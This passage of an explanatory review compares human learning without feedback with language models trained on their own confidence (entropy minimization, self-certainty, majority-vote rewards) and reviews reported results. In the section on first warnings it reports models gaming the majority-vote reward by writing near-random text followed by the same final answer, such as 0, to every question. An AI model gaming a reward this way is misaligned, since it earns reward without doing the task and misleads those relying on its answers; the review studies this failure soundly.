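The same practice helped most aligned learners and harmed most misaligned ones. On the other 10 objects, where the body indicated the right answer, more people improved than got worse in both groups. So a misaligned learner could get better at the common cases while getting worse at the ones that exposed her mistake.

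The researchers grouped people by accuracy over the last four blocks, including the ninth, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Someone who happened to do well in the ninth block was more likely to count as both aligned and improved. Another of their analyses avoids this problem by using only accuracy before feedback stopped. People whose accuracy was high at that stage were more likely to improve, and people whose accuracy was low were more likely to get worse, whereas chance alone would have pulled both groups towards the average. But this earlier accuracy only weakly predicted individual changes.

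The experiment didn't measure confidence. Bröker and colleagues reproduced the pattern with two simple models that treated their own best guess as the correct label, however uncertain that guess was. Confidence may affect how strongly people reinforce an answer, but it isn't needed to explain these results.

Bröker and colleagues leave open how much alignment is enough. Experiments on people suggest five more specific conditions for improvement. Researchers have directly varied or measured conditions 1, 2 and 4. Conditions 3 and 5 are inferences from several studies designed for other purposes.

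### Condition 1: First answers are mostly right

*Augmented Hebbian reweighting* (Liu, Lu and Dosher, 2010) tested how accurate people need to be to learn without feedback. Twenty-four people judged which way a striped patch leaned, in 320 trials a day for six days. A staircase adjusted the contrast to keep each person's accuracy near either 65% or 85%. Half of them heard a beep after each right answer, and the other half got no feedback. The table shows how much the contrast threshold fell in each group of six, with a larger fall meaning more learning.

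| Accuracy during training | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 33.2% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 27.5% | 23.2% |

At 85% accuracy, people learned about as much without feedback as with it. At 65%, they learned almost nothing without feedback but improved a great deal with it, so the patches weren't too faint to learn from. The groups were small, and the 0.7% figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. However, *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy* reports a similar failure, in which people who judged hard-to-distinguish spiral patterns without feedback did not improve significantly.

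Liu and colleagues explain their results with Petrov, Dosher and Lu's Hebbian model. It has 35 detectors, tuned to different tilts and stripe widths, and learns by giving more weight to the useful ones. Each answer strengthens the connections from the detectors that favoured it. These tend to include the useful detectors when the answer is right, but are usually others activated by noise when it is wrong. At 85% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost six to one, so the useful detectors gain weight over time. At 65%, the ratio is less than two to one, and learning can become slow and erratic or fail.

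In the model, feedback solves this problem by pushing the response towards the right answer before the connections change. With the same learning rate for all four groups, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in thresholds. The model has no confidence signal, so getting most answers right seems to matter whether or not learning is driven by confidence.

In this experiment, being right more often than not wasn't enough for people to improve, at least over 1,920 trials. Low accuracy didn't make them worse either. Their thresholds stayed about the same, whereas most of the misaligned learners in the 2022 category experiment got worse on the telltale objects.

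### Condition 2: Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

If two people are equally accurate, the one who can better tell which of her answers are right should learn more. In Hainguerlot and colleagues' dot-counting experiment, the people who worked out what the shapes meant had higher metacognitive efficiency (0.97) than those who didn't (0.76). Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity corrected for accuracy on the task.

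A simpler measure, how much more confident people were when they were right than when they were wrong, gave the same result. The difference was 8.9 percentage points for those who identified all three shapes and 5.8 points for the others (p = 0.03). In a statistical model that also accounted for memory and initial accuracy, an increase of 0.21 in metacognitive efficiency, equal to the difference between the two groups, was associated with about 50% higher odds of identifying all three shapes. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a person guessing at random would identify all three one time in six, and lucky guessers would reduce the measured difference between the groups.

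The people who identified the two informative shapes also used them, although these shapes pointed to the correct circle only 75% of the time. These people were right 80% of the time when a shape pointed to the correct circle and 66% of the time when it pointed to the wrong one. The others were right about 70% of the time in both cases.

This is the most direct evidence that metacognitive sensitivity matters for learning without feedback, but it is correlational. Some unmeasured trait, such as steady attention, could improve both confidence judgments and learning. A stronger test would be to improve some people's metacognitive sensitivity through training and then measure whether they learn more. Metacognitive sensitivity may also matter mainly when feedback is missing, since Zizlsperger and colleagues found no such link in people who saw their scores.

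### Condition 3: Errors are not systematic and confident

Someone who sorted only by the body in the 2022 category experiment would get 10 of every 16 objects right, or 62.5%. That is close to the 65% accuracy in Liu and colleagues' harder condition, where practice without feedback did no measurable harm. The results probably differed because people made different kinds of mistakes. Many errors with faint patches come from random noise, which changes from one trial to the next. People who go by the body repeat the same mistake for the same reason, so each error makes the next one more likely.

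Suppose Cara and Dan both get 65% right on a test where each question has two possible answers. Cara has a 65% chance of getting any question right, while Dan always gets the same 35% of the questions wrong. They each answer every question five times and adopt their most frequent answer. Cara's score rises to 76% because her right answers to a question usually outnumber her wrong ones, while Dan's stays at 65% because he repeats each mistake all five times.

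Children learning plurals seem to show the same effect. Bröker and colleagues cite research in which practising regular plurals, such as "dogs", without feedback made younger children worse at irregular ones, such as "mice". These children still tended to apply the regular rule everywhere. The same practice made older children, who knew more exceptions, better at irregular plurals.

Confidence should make systematic errors more harmful, because a learner who trusts her confident answers will also trust the errors she is confident in. Koriat's misleading questions and Milička and colleagues' experiment with AI-written text both produced such errors. Condition 3 combines those results with the studies in which people got worse over time, and no single experiment has tested it.

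### Condition 4: The difficulty stays in an informative range

A staircase can keep a task easy enough for confidence to be useful but hard enough to leave something to learn. In *Mixed training at high and low accuracy levels leads to perceptual learning*, Liu, Lu and Dosher (2011) tested another approach, mixing easy trials with hard ones.

They gave 36 people a nearly identical tilt task, again in groups of six. One staircase kept the hard trials at 65% accuracy and another kept the easy ones at 85%. The table shows how far thresholds fell on the hard trials.

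| Training | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard trials only | 36.5% | 10.1% (not significant) |
| Hard and easy trials mixed equally | 36.3% | 32.2% |

Adding easy trials improved people's performance on the hard trials almost as much as adding feedback did. In the Hebbian model, this happens because easy and hard trials use the same connections, so learning which detectors are useful on easy trials also helps on hard ones. In simulations, the model needed easy trials to make up roughly a quarter of the mixture. Liu and colleagues did not test this prediction on people.

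Asher and Hibbard (2019), in *The effect of feedback and stimulus presentation protocol on perceptual learning*, also mixed easy and hard trials, using both moving and still patterns. People learned both with and without feedback. Mixing doesn't always help, though. In the 2006 experiment by Seitz and colleagues, people did not learn without feedback even though the training included easy examples.

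The benefit of mixing easy and hard trials is somewhat hard to explain with Guggenmos and colleagues' confidence model, because in that model a run of easy patches can make people learn the wrong thing from a hard one. Liu and colleagues' participants improved on the hard trials anyway. They may have learned enough from the easy trials to outweigh this problem, or people may keep separate expectations for clear and faint patches. The Hebbian model can explain the improvement without either assumption.

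Liu and colleagues didn't test accuracy above 85%, so their experiments show that tasks can be too hard for learning without feedback but don't show whether they can be too easy.

### Condition 5: Confidence is judged against a standard that learning does not move

Nothing stops a learner from drifting if she judges her answers against her own beliefs and then changes those beliefs to fit the answers. In Ptasczynski and colleagues' model of the scratch-card game, a symbol's value determines the person's confidence, which then raises the value. In Kalish and colleagues' experiments, people moved the boundary between two categories to fit the new objects they saw, even when they had started with a correct rule. A young zebra finch, by contrast, can compare its song with its tutor's, which doesn't change as the finch practices.

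*Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether people can return to a correct standard after being led away from it. In the first two experiments, students judged whether the lower of two vertical lines was shifted left or right of the upper one. Half of the shifts were large and easy to see. The researchers gave some students mostly false feedback on the smaller shifts, then stopped all feedback.

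In the first experiment, students received the false feedback after single answers. In the second, they estimated how many of their last eight answers were right, and the computer gave them a total that contradicted the estimate. The third experiment used similar false totals but left out the large shifts, and students judged whether the lines were shifted at all. The table shows the accuracy of the groups that received mostly false feedback, with 12 students in each group.

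| Judgment | Start | Under false feedback | After feedback stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, medium shifts | 78% | 48% | 73% |
| Experiment 1, small shifts | 47% | 24% | 49% |
| Experiment 2, small shifts | 98% | 77% | 92% |
| Experiment 3, shifted or aligned | 66% | 49% | 58% |

In the first two experiments, people recovered without anyone correcting them. The large shifts may have helped by giving them clear examples of left and right. In the first experiment, false feedback on the smaller shifts didn't significantly change people's accuracy on the large ones. In the third experiment, where the categories were hard to tell apart from the start, the recovery was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Yang and colleagues conclude that people can use their own judgment to correct themselves when the categories are clear, but not when they are fuzzy.

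The third experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion. Another group received feedback that roughly agreed with their own estimates. Their accuracy also fell, from 64% to 43%, and didn't recover, so false feedback can't be the whole explanation. The task had changed too, and no group in any of the experiments received only true feedback. Some students in the first two experiments may also have answered to please the computer and stopped when the feedback ended, without ever changing how they saw the lines.

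Condition 5 is therefore the least certain of the five. It fits the scratch-card model and the shifting-category, songbird and vernier results, but these studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would give two groups identical training, then have both practise without feedback while only one occasionally sees the original labelled examples. If the condition is right, the group that sees them should drift less.

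### When favouring one's own view can help

Self-reinforcement also affects how a learner weighs new evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, Rollwage and Fleming (2021) used simulations to show that this bias can help a learner with unusually good metacognition.

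The simulated learners choose between two options after seeing one piece of noisy evidence, then see a second piece and make a final choice. The evidence is measured in log-odds, where positive numbers favour the learner's initial choice, negative numbers favour the other option, and zero means both are equally likely. An unbiased learner adds the two pieces together. A biased learner multiplies supporting evidence by 1 + b and opposing evidence by 1 − b, where b is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1.

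The third learner is biased only to the extent that it is confident. It replaces b with

b × 2 × (confidence − 0.5)

so it has no bias when it is 50% sure and the full bias when it is 100% sure. The table shows what happens with b = 1 when the second piece of evidence is −2.5, which counts against the initial choice.

| First evidence | Initial confidence | Unbiased | Always biased | Biased when confident |
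| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 | 62% | −2.0, switches | +0.5, stays | −1.4, switches |
| +2.0 | 88% | −0.5, switches | +2.0, stays | +1.4, stays |

The learner that is always biased ignores opposing evidence even when its first choice was little better than a guess. In the simulations, a strong bias of this kind lowered accuracy from 85% to about 77%. Making the bias depend on confidence removed most of the harm, because the learner still used opposing evidence when it was unsure.

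The result then depended on metacognitive efficiency. The confidence-weighted learner did worse than the unbiased one when efficiency was below 1 and better when it was above 1, though the differences were only about two to three percentage points. At 1, with evidence of medium strength, the two did not differ significantly. Average efficiency across all 65 people in Hainguerlot and colleagues' experiment was 0.87, so a typical participant would probably have lost a little accuracy from such a bias.

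An efficiency above 1 means that confidence contains information the learner didn't use when it first chose, as when someone presses a key and instantly realises it was wrong. In Rollwage and Fleming's model, this information comes from a separate, partly independent sample of evidence, which the unbiased learner never uses. An unbiased learner that combined all three pieces of evidence optimally would do at least as well as the biased one, so the biased learner's advantage comes from the extra information, not from the bias itself.

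This supports conditions 2 and 5, since confidence is most useful when it distinguishes right judgments from wrong ones and draws on something other than the judgment it evaluates. But the simulated learners always received a second piece of outside evidence, and their decision rules never changed. So the simulations show how confidence can make a learner more or less open to correction, but they don't show how beliefs change without correction.

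### Why practice tests usually help

Research on studying seems to contradict the idea that practice without feedback can do harm. Students who take practice tests between study sessions consistently learn more than students who take no tests or reread the material. Bröker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which tests without feedback helped about as much as tests with it. If people reinforce whatever they answer, at least some of the tests without feedback should have made students' mistakes worse.

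Bröker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that researchers may have under-reported such harm. They point to occasional findings that the benefit depends on how proficient or confident the learner is. Under-reporting is possible, but a lack of reports is not evidence of harm.

Condition 1 is another possible explanation. Students normally study the correct material before a practice test, so many of their answers are right, and recalling a right answer strengthens it. Average scores could then rise even if a few mistakes became harder to correct. Researchers could check this by tracking the questions each student got wrong on the first test, especially those answered confidently. If those mistakes are no more common later than they would have been without the test, the self-reinforcement account needs revising.

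### Five predictions for machines

Some of these conditions may be easier to test in language models than in people. Bröker and colleagues note that measuring how people see objects by asking them to compare the objects gives them extra practice and may change how they see them. A language model's parameters don't change unless somebody trains it. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of its answers, check them against an answer key the model isn't given, and only then train it on its own confidence.

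The human findings need some translation. Most of the experiments had two possible answers, whereas a mathematics problem can have any number of wrong ones. If a model is right in 40% of its rollouts and its errors are spread over many different answers, the right answer can still be the most common one. With that adjustment, the five conditions lead to these predictions:

1. **First answers are mostly right.** A model should improve most on kinds of questions where the right answer is already clearly its most common one. Where right answers are rare and errors are scattered, training should achieve little.
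2. **Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.** Of two models with the same initial accuracy, the one whose confidence better separates right from wrong rollouts to the same question should improve more. Better calibration alone should make little difference.
3. **Errors are not systematic and confident (inferred).** If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question and is sure of it, training should make that answer more common. This should happen even if the model is right about most other questions.
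4. **The difficulty stays in an informative range.** A model that trains on a mixture of hard questions and ones it usually gets right should improve more on the hard questions than a model that trains on hard questions alone. Questions it always answers correctly with equal confidence should add almost nothing.
5. **Confidence is judged against a standard that learning does not move (inferred).** A model whose answers are scored by a fixed copy of its original self should take longer to go wrong than one scored by its own changing confidence. If the original model was confidently wrong, however, the fixed copy will keep rewarding the same mistakes.

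## How is a language model trained on its own certainty?

The five predictions treat a model's confidence as a single thing, but training on confidence requires measuring it as a number. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can rank the same two answers differently.

The idea behind all of them is older than language models. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimization, which trains a program that sorts things into categories to be more decisive about unlabelled examples. In 2013, Lee proposed pseudo-labelling, in which the program treats its own confident answers as correct labels. According to He and colleagues, both methods come from the principle that the boundary between two categories should run through a gap with few examples. People in Kalish and colleagues' experiments tended to move their boundaries to such gaps. In 2020, a method called Tent used entropy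 minimization to adapt already trained image classifiers to new kinds of pictures.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that a reasonably capable language model is more likely to be right when it is confident. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues compare the training to an exam in which a student who can't ask anyone for help revises her reasoning until she feels sure enough, but they note that feeling sure doesn't guarantee being right.

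### One training step

Each step of Zhao and colleagues' method covers 128 problems, with seven solutions to each, so one pass through their 7,500 problems takes about 59 steps. The table shows invented scores for four solutions to one problem.

| Solution | Certainty score | Score minus the group's average | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14.2 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| B | 14.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
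| C | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 13.5 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The rescaling divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here about 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in A and B more probable and those in D less probable, in proportion to the values in the last column. All the tokens in a solution share its score, so even a correct line of algebra in D becomes less likely. The method penalizes departures from the starting model and also limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective.

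Because of the rescaling, only the relative scores matter. If the differences between the four scores had been a hundredth as large, the last column would be the same and training would change the model just as much. In the models of human learning, by contrast, a small confidence prediction error causes a small change.

The step treats the scores as fixed, so it makes high-scoring solutions more common but doesn't directly adjust the parameters to raise a given solution's score. Agarwal and colleagues also tried increasing certainty directly. They had a model generate solutions, then adjusted its parameters to make it less uncertain about each token, without comparing the solutions.

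### Scoring certainty token by token

Self-certainty, the score that Zhao and colleagues use, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, meaning equal for every token. At each position in a solution, a program calculates

self-certainty = −(1 ÷ V) × the sum of ln(V × p) over all V tokens

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is each token's probability. It then averages the result over all positions. If every token is equally likely, V × p is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the self-certainty.

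Entropy measures uncertainty, so here the reward is its negative:

entropy = −the sum of p × ln(p) over all V tokens

The two scores usually point the same way, but not always. The table compares them for an imaginary vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty (higher = surer) | Entropy (lower = surer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
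| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 | 0.17 |

In the second row, the model gives one token a clearly higher probability than the others. In the third, two tokens have similar probabilities and the rest have almost none. The model is more certain in the second row as measured by entropy, but more certain in the third as measured by self-certainty, which depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them unlikely at any given point. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as those probabilities approach zero, whereas entropy can't fall below zero.

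A solution's length can also affect how certain it is judged to be. Prabhudesai and colleagues average the entropy over a solution's tokens, and Agarwal and colleagues add it up. Suppose one solution has 100 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 each and another has 200 tokens with 0.2 each. Lower entropy means greater certainty, so the longer solution is judged more certain by the average (0.2 against 0.3) but less certain by the total (40 against 30). Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long answers than entropy-based measures.

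Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, point out that when certainty is averaged over a solution, high certainty in some parts can hide doubt in others, so a wrong solution can outscore a right one. They instead rank each solution's tokens from most to least certain and compare solutions at several levels of the ranking. A solution earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others it is compared with. A token's position may also matter. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens, where the final answer usually is, correlated best with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens correlated little with it.

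### Scoring the whole answer

Sequence probability is the chance that the model would generate exactly this solution. To calculate it, a program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the solution:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p (last token)

Agarwal and colleagues use the logarithm of the solution's probability, which turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. Short solutions have an advantage either way. If every token has a probability of 99%, a 100-token solution has a probability of 37% and a 200-token solution only 13%, even though the model was equally sure at every step.

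Unlike self-certainty and entropy, sequence probability depends on which tokens the software picked. Suppose the model gives "5" a 97% chance and "6" a 1% chance, and the software randomly picks "6". The self-certainty and entropy at that position are the same as if it had picked "5", but the sequence probability is 97 times lower.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the majority-vote reward, which requires only the final answers:

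reward = 1 if the rollout's answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0

If seven rollouts give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 20, the three that answer 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even though 12 has less than half of the votes. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers for each vote and train on 32 of them. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues tested a reward equal to the share of all rollouts that give the same answer, which here is 3/7 for 12 and 2/7 for 15.

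Voting works best when answers are short and easy to compare, as in mathematics. It is harder to apply to computer programs, because two correct programs may not share a single line. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) partly solves this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning before counting them.

A vote also discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting reduces all the rollouts to one winning answer and treats every other answer as equally bad. The winning answer therefore gets the same reward whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

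Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the winning answer may be wrong. One is bad luck in a small sample. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the wrong one still wins the vote 29% of the time with seven rollouts, but only about 5% of the time with 63. The other is that the model favours the wrong answer, in which case adding rollouts makes that answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can generally detect this second problem without outside supervision, so their method addresses the first.

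*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) calls scores of the first kind "certainty-based" and scores that rely on agreement between rollouts "ensemble-based". *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that the certainty-based scores all measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The two kinds of score can disagree. A model might be uncertain how to word each line of a proof and yet reach the same answer in every rollout. It might also reach different answers depending on how it began, even if it was certain of every line after that.

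### Where the training leads

He and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, a model that undergoes majority-vote training for long enough will always give the answer that was most frequent at the start. They call this sharpening, because it moves probability onto answers the model was already likely to give.

Their proof starts from an idealized step, which finds the best compromise between earning reward and staying close to the current model. A number called β sets how much departures from the current model cost. The best compromise has a known solution:

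new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ total

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Since the most frequent answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, its new probability is

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

Each step multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1. An answer that starts at 60% probability has odds of 1.5 to 1, which rise to 4.1, 11.1 and then 30.1 to 1 over the next three steps.

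| Idealized steps | Favoured answer | All other answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |

The numbers are the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

Real training steps cover only part of this distance. If each one went a tenth of the way, the end point would be the same, but the first step would raise the favoured answer only from 60% to 62%, and reaching 97% would take a little over 40 steps.

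The first assumption is that the same answer wins every vote. The second is that every training step makes at least some minimum progress towards the idealized result. He et al. checked both on four mathematics problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per vote. The winning answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the attempts rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem, that share grew from less than 7% at the start to 99% after 50 steps.

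With that many votes, the first assumption is easy to meet. But He and colleagues normally used eight rollouts, which they consider reasonably stable. An answer with a 6.6% share would be missing from 58% of groups of eight, so another answer would often win the vote and be strengthened by training. The theorem is therefore a better guide to questions where one answer is clearly the most common than to questions where the answers are scattered. It also treats each question separately, whereas in practice training on one question changes the model's answers to others.

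For the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. It assumes that more probable solutions earn higher rewards, which is true of sequence probability by definition. They acknowledge that this isn't always true of self-certainty, which needs a separate analysis. Token entropy seems to have the same problem, because its value at each position doesn't depend on which token the model picked, but they include it in the sketch. Both scores still reward solutions in which the model's probabilities are concentrated, so some sharpening is likely, but the theorem doesn't show which answer would become most probable.

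### A higher average with surer mistakes

Sharpening can raise a model's average score and strengthen its errors at the same time. Suppose a test has ten questions. On seven, the model gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. The table applies the same idealized steps to every question, again with β = 1.

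| Idealized steps | Right answer on the seven questions | Right answer on the three questions | Average accuracy | Average probability of the favoured answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 86% | 8% | 63% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 3% | 67% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 1% | 69% | 98% |
| Full sharpening | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Training raises average accuracy by 15 points, but the model now makes the same three mistakes every time, which the average doesn't show. Before training, seven attempts at a hard question would include a right answer 79% of the time, and someone able to check the answers could pick it out. After full sharpening, the model would never produce a right answer to such a question, however many attempts it made.

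The model's confidence has also become less useful. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy has grown from 18 points to 30. Its confidence is now equally high for right and wrong answers, so, like Ana's answer of "70%" every time, it doesn't help identify which answers to doubt.

The untrained model would also have scored 70% if it had answered each question many times and submitted its most frequent answer. In this example, sharpening lets the model reach that score without the repeated attempts, but doesn't raise it any higher. Zuo and colleagues report that trained models can beat this limit, which would require learning on some questions to help with others.

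The outcome depends on how often the model's favourite answer is right. If the model favoured the right answer on only three of the ten questions, with the other numbers unchanged, its accuracy would fall from 35% to 30%.

### What the model compares its confidence with

Guggenmos and colleagues' model and the best-fitting version of Ptasczynski and colleagues' model both compare confidence with a single running average of past confidence. Language-model training normally compares it with the average confidence across the current attempts at the same question.

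Suppose a model makes two attempts at an easy question and two at a hard one.

| Attempt | Confidence | Minus a shared baseline (0.55) | Minus the question's own average | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question, first | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Easy question, second | 0.8 | +0.25 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hard question, first | 0.3 | −0.25 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Hard question, second | 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −1 |

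In the human model, the choice of baseline changes which options gain value. It would matter less for a language model, because the probabilities of all possible solutions to a question must add up to 100%. If training pushes down the probabilities of both attempts at the hard question, the two pushes mostly cancel out, leaving only the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues note that subtracting a baseline makes training steadier without changing its average direction.

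The rescaling matters more because it gives the better of two poor guesses on the hard question the same weight as the better of two good attempts on the easy one. A person using the shared baseline would have treated a confidence of 0.3 as a reason to weaken the answer. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* restores some of the information lost in rescaling by discarding questions on which the model's answers vary too much to be reliable. It also discards questions on which the answers already agree closely, since further training there adds little and risks overconfidence.

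### When does the learning stop?

In the scratch-card game, a separate expectation for each symbol would compare choosing that symbol now with choosing it before. It would eventually catch up with the person's confidence, and she would stop learning. A per-question baseline doesn't stop a model's learning in the same way, because it compares one answer with other answers to the same question. A signal remains as long as their scores differ.

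With majority voting, the training signal disappears only when every rollout in the group gives the same answer. For a question with two possible answers and seven rollouts, this happens about 3% of the time when the favoured answer has a probability of 60%, 21% when it has a probability of 80%, and 81% when it has a probability of 97%. Training therefore slows down as the model becomes more certain, but each remaining disagreement still pushes the model further toward the majority answer. If six rollouts give the same answer and the seventh gives a different one, the six score +0.4 each after rescaling and the seventh scores −2.4, even if it is the only correct one.

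Certainty-based scores are even less likely to tie. Two differently worded solutions almost never have exactly the same self-certainty, and rescaling turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized signal. Since self-certainty has no maximum, it can also keep rising after the model's answers have stopped improving. In two of the runs Lu and colleagues describe, self-certainty rose while accuracy on test problems fell to zero.

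The penalty for moving away from the starting model could stop the process earlier. In the theorem, the penalty restarts from the current model after every step, so it slows the movement without limiting how far it goes. But Zhao and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues measure the distance from the original model. With majority voting, no rescaling and β = 1, measuring it that way would hold the probability of the favoured answer at 80%, because the first idealized step already reaches the best compromise between reward and penalty.

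In practice, the penalty is far too weak for that. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.005, and Agarwal and colleagues set it to 0.001. With a majority-vote reward, even the larger value would put the best compromise at almost 100%. Agarwal and colleagues say their penalty does not affect the reduction in entropy, and He and colleagues used no penalty in their standard runs. Training is gradual mainly because each update is small.

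That leaves the developers to decide when to stop. Zuo and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance, at 10 rounds for a set of 500 problems and 80 for a much smaller one. Agarwal and colleagues used the model's results on separate validation problems to decide when to stop, which normally means checking its answers against known correct answers. Such a check resembles the staircase in Guggenmos and colleagues' experiment, which also relied on answers the learners never saw.

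## What happened when language models were trained this way?

The papers that introduced these rewards in 2025 reported large gains. Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the number before the "B" in each name). The table shows the share of grade-school and competition mathematics problems that each model solved before training, after training on the true answers, and after training on self-certainty.

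| Model | School: before | True answers | Self-certainty | Competition: before | True answers | Self-certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 74.7% | 71.1% | 9.0% | 56.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 82.9% | 87.3% | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 67.4% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
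| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | not tested | 86.4% | 79.4% | not tested | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 43.6% | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.1% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 37.2% |

Training on self-certainty worked about as well as training on the true answers, and some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. After training on self-certainty using only mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 15.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, up from 9.3%. The copy trained on true answers solved 8.5%.

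Some of these gains probably have little to do with mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B started near zero because it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. Qwen3-14B could already solve 79% of the competition problems, so it probably did not fail half of the school problems for lack of mathematical skill. The gains also came early. After only ten steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% and 61.8%, slightly more than at the end of training.

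Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote reward also produced large gains. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening alone can't make majority answers more accurate. In a similar result from He and colleagues, the untrained 7B model got 50.8% of competition problems right when it gave its most frequent answer from 1,024 attempts, while the trained model averaged 68.1% with a single attempt. Training on some questions must have helped with others.

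### The first warnings

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on three sets of mathematics problems. At its best, the model roughly doubled its average score on three competition tests. When trained on two of the sets, it matched a copy trained on true answers. When trained on the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it matched the copy at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the copy kept improving.

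The reward jumped just as the test scores fell. The model had started to write almost random text, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns the full reward because all the rollouts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, right after deriving the correct formula.

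The sharpening theorem from He and colleagues doesn't predict this, because it treats each question separately. In a real model, one answer can spread to every question.

*No Free Lunch* found that problems appeared even sooner with certainty-based rewards. The researchers trained several small models on the same 7,500 problems that Zhao and colleagues used. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for some of their runs.

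| Model and reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
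| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

According to the paper's summary, scores rise early and then fall below the starting point. That fits the first two rows, but the next two models were still far above their starting scores at step 80, and the mathematics-specialised model was still improving. The last model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, got worse from the start. The first row is also hard to reconcile with the result from Zhao and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-3B finished at 61.2% after about 59 steps with the same reward and a very similar set-up. Small differences in the training set-up seem to matter a great deal.

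*No Free Lunch* also examined what the early gain consisted of. It sorted Qwen2.5-3B's MATH500 answers by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format.

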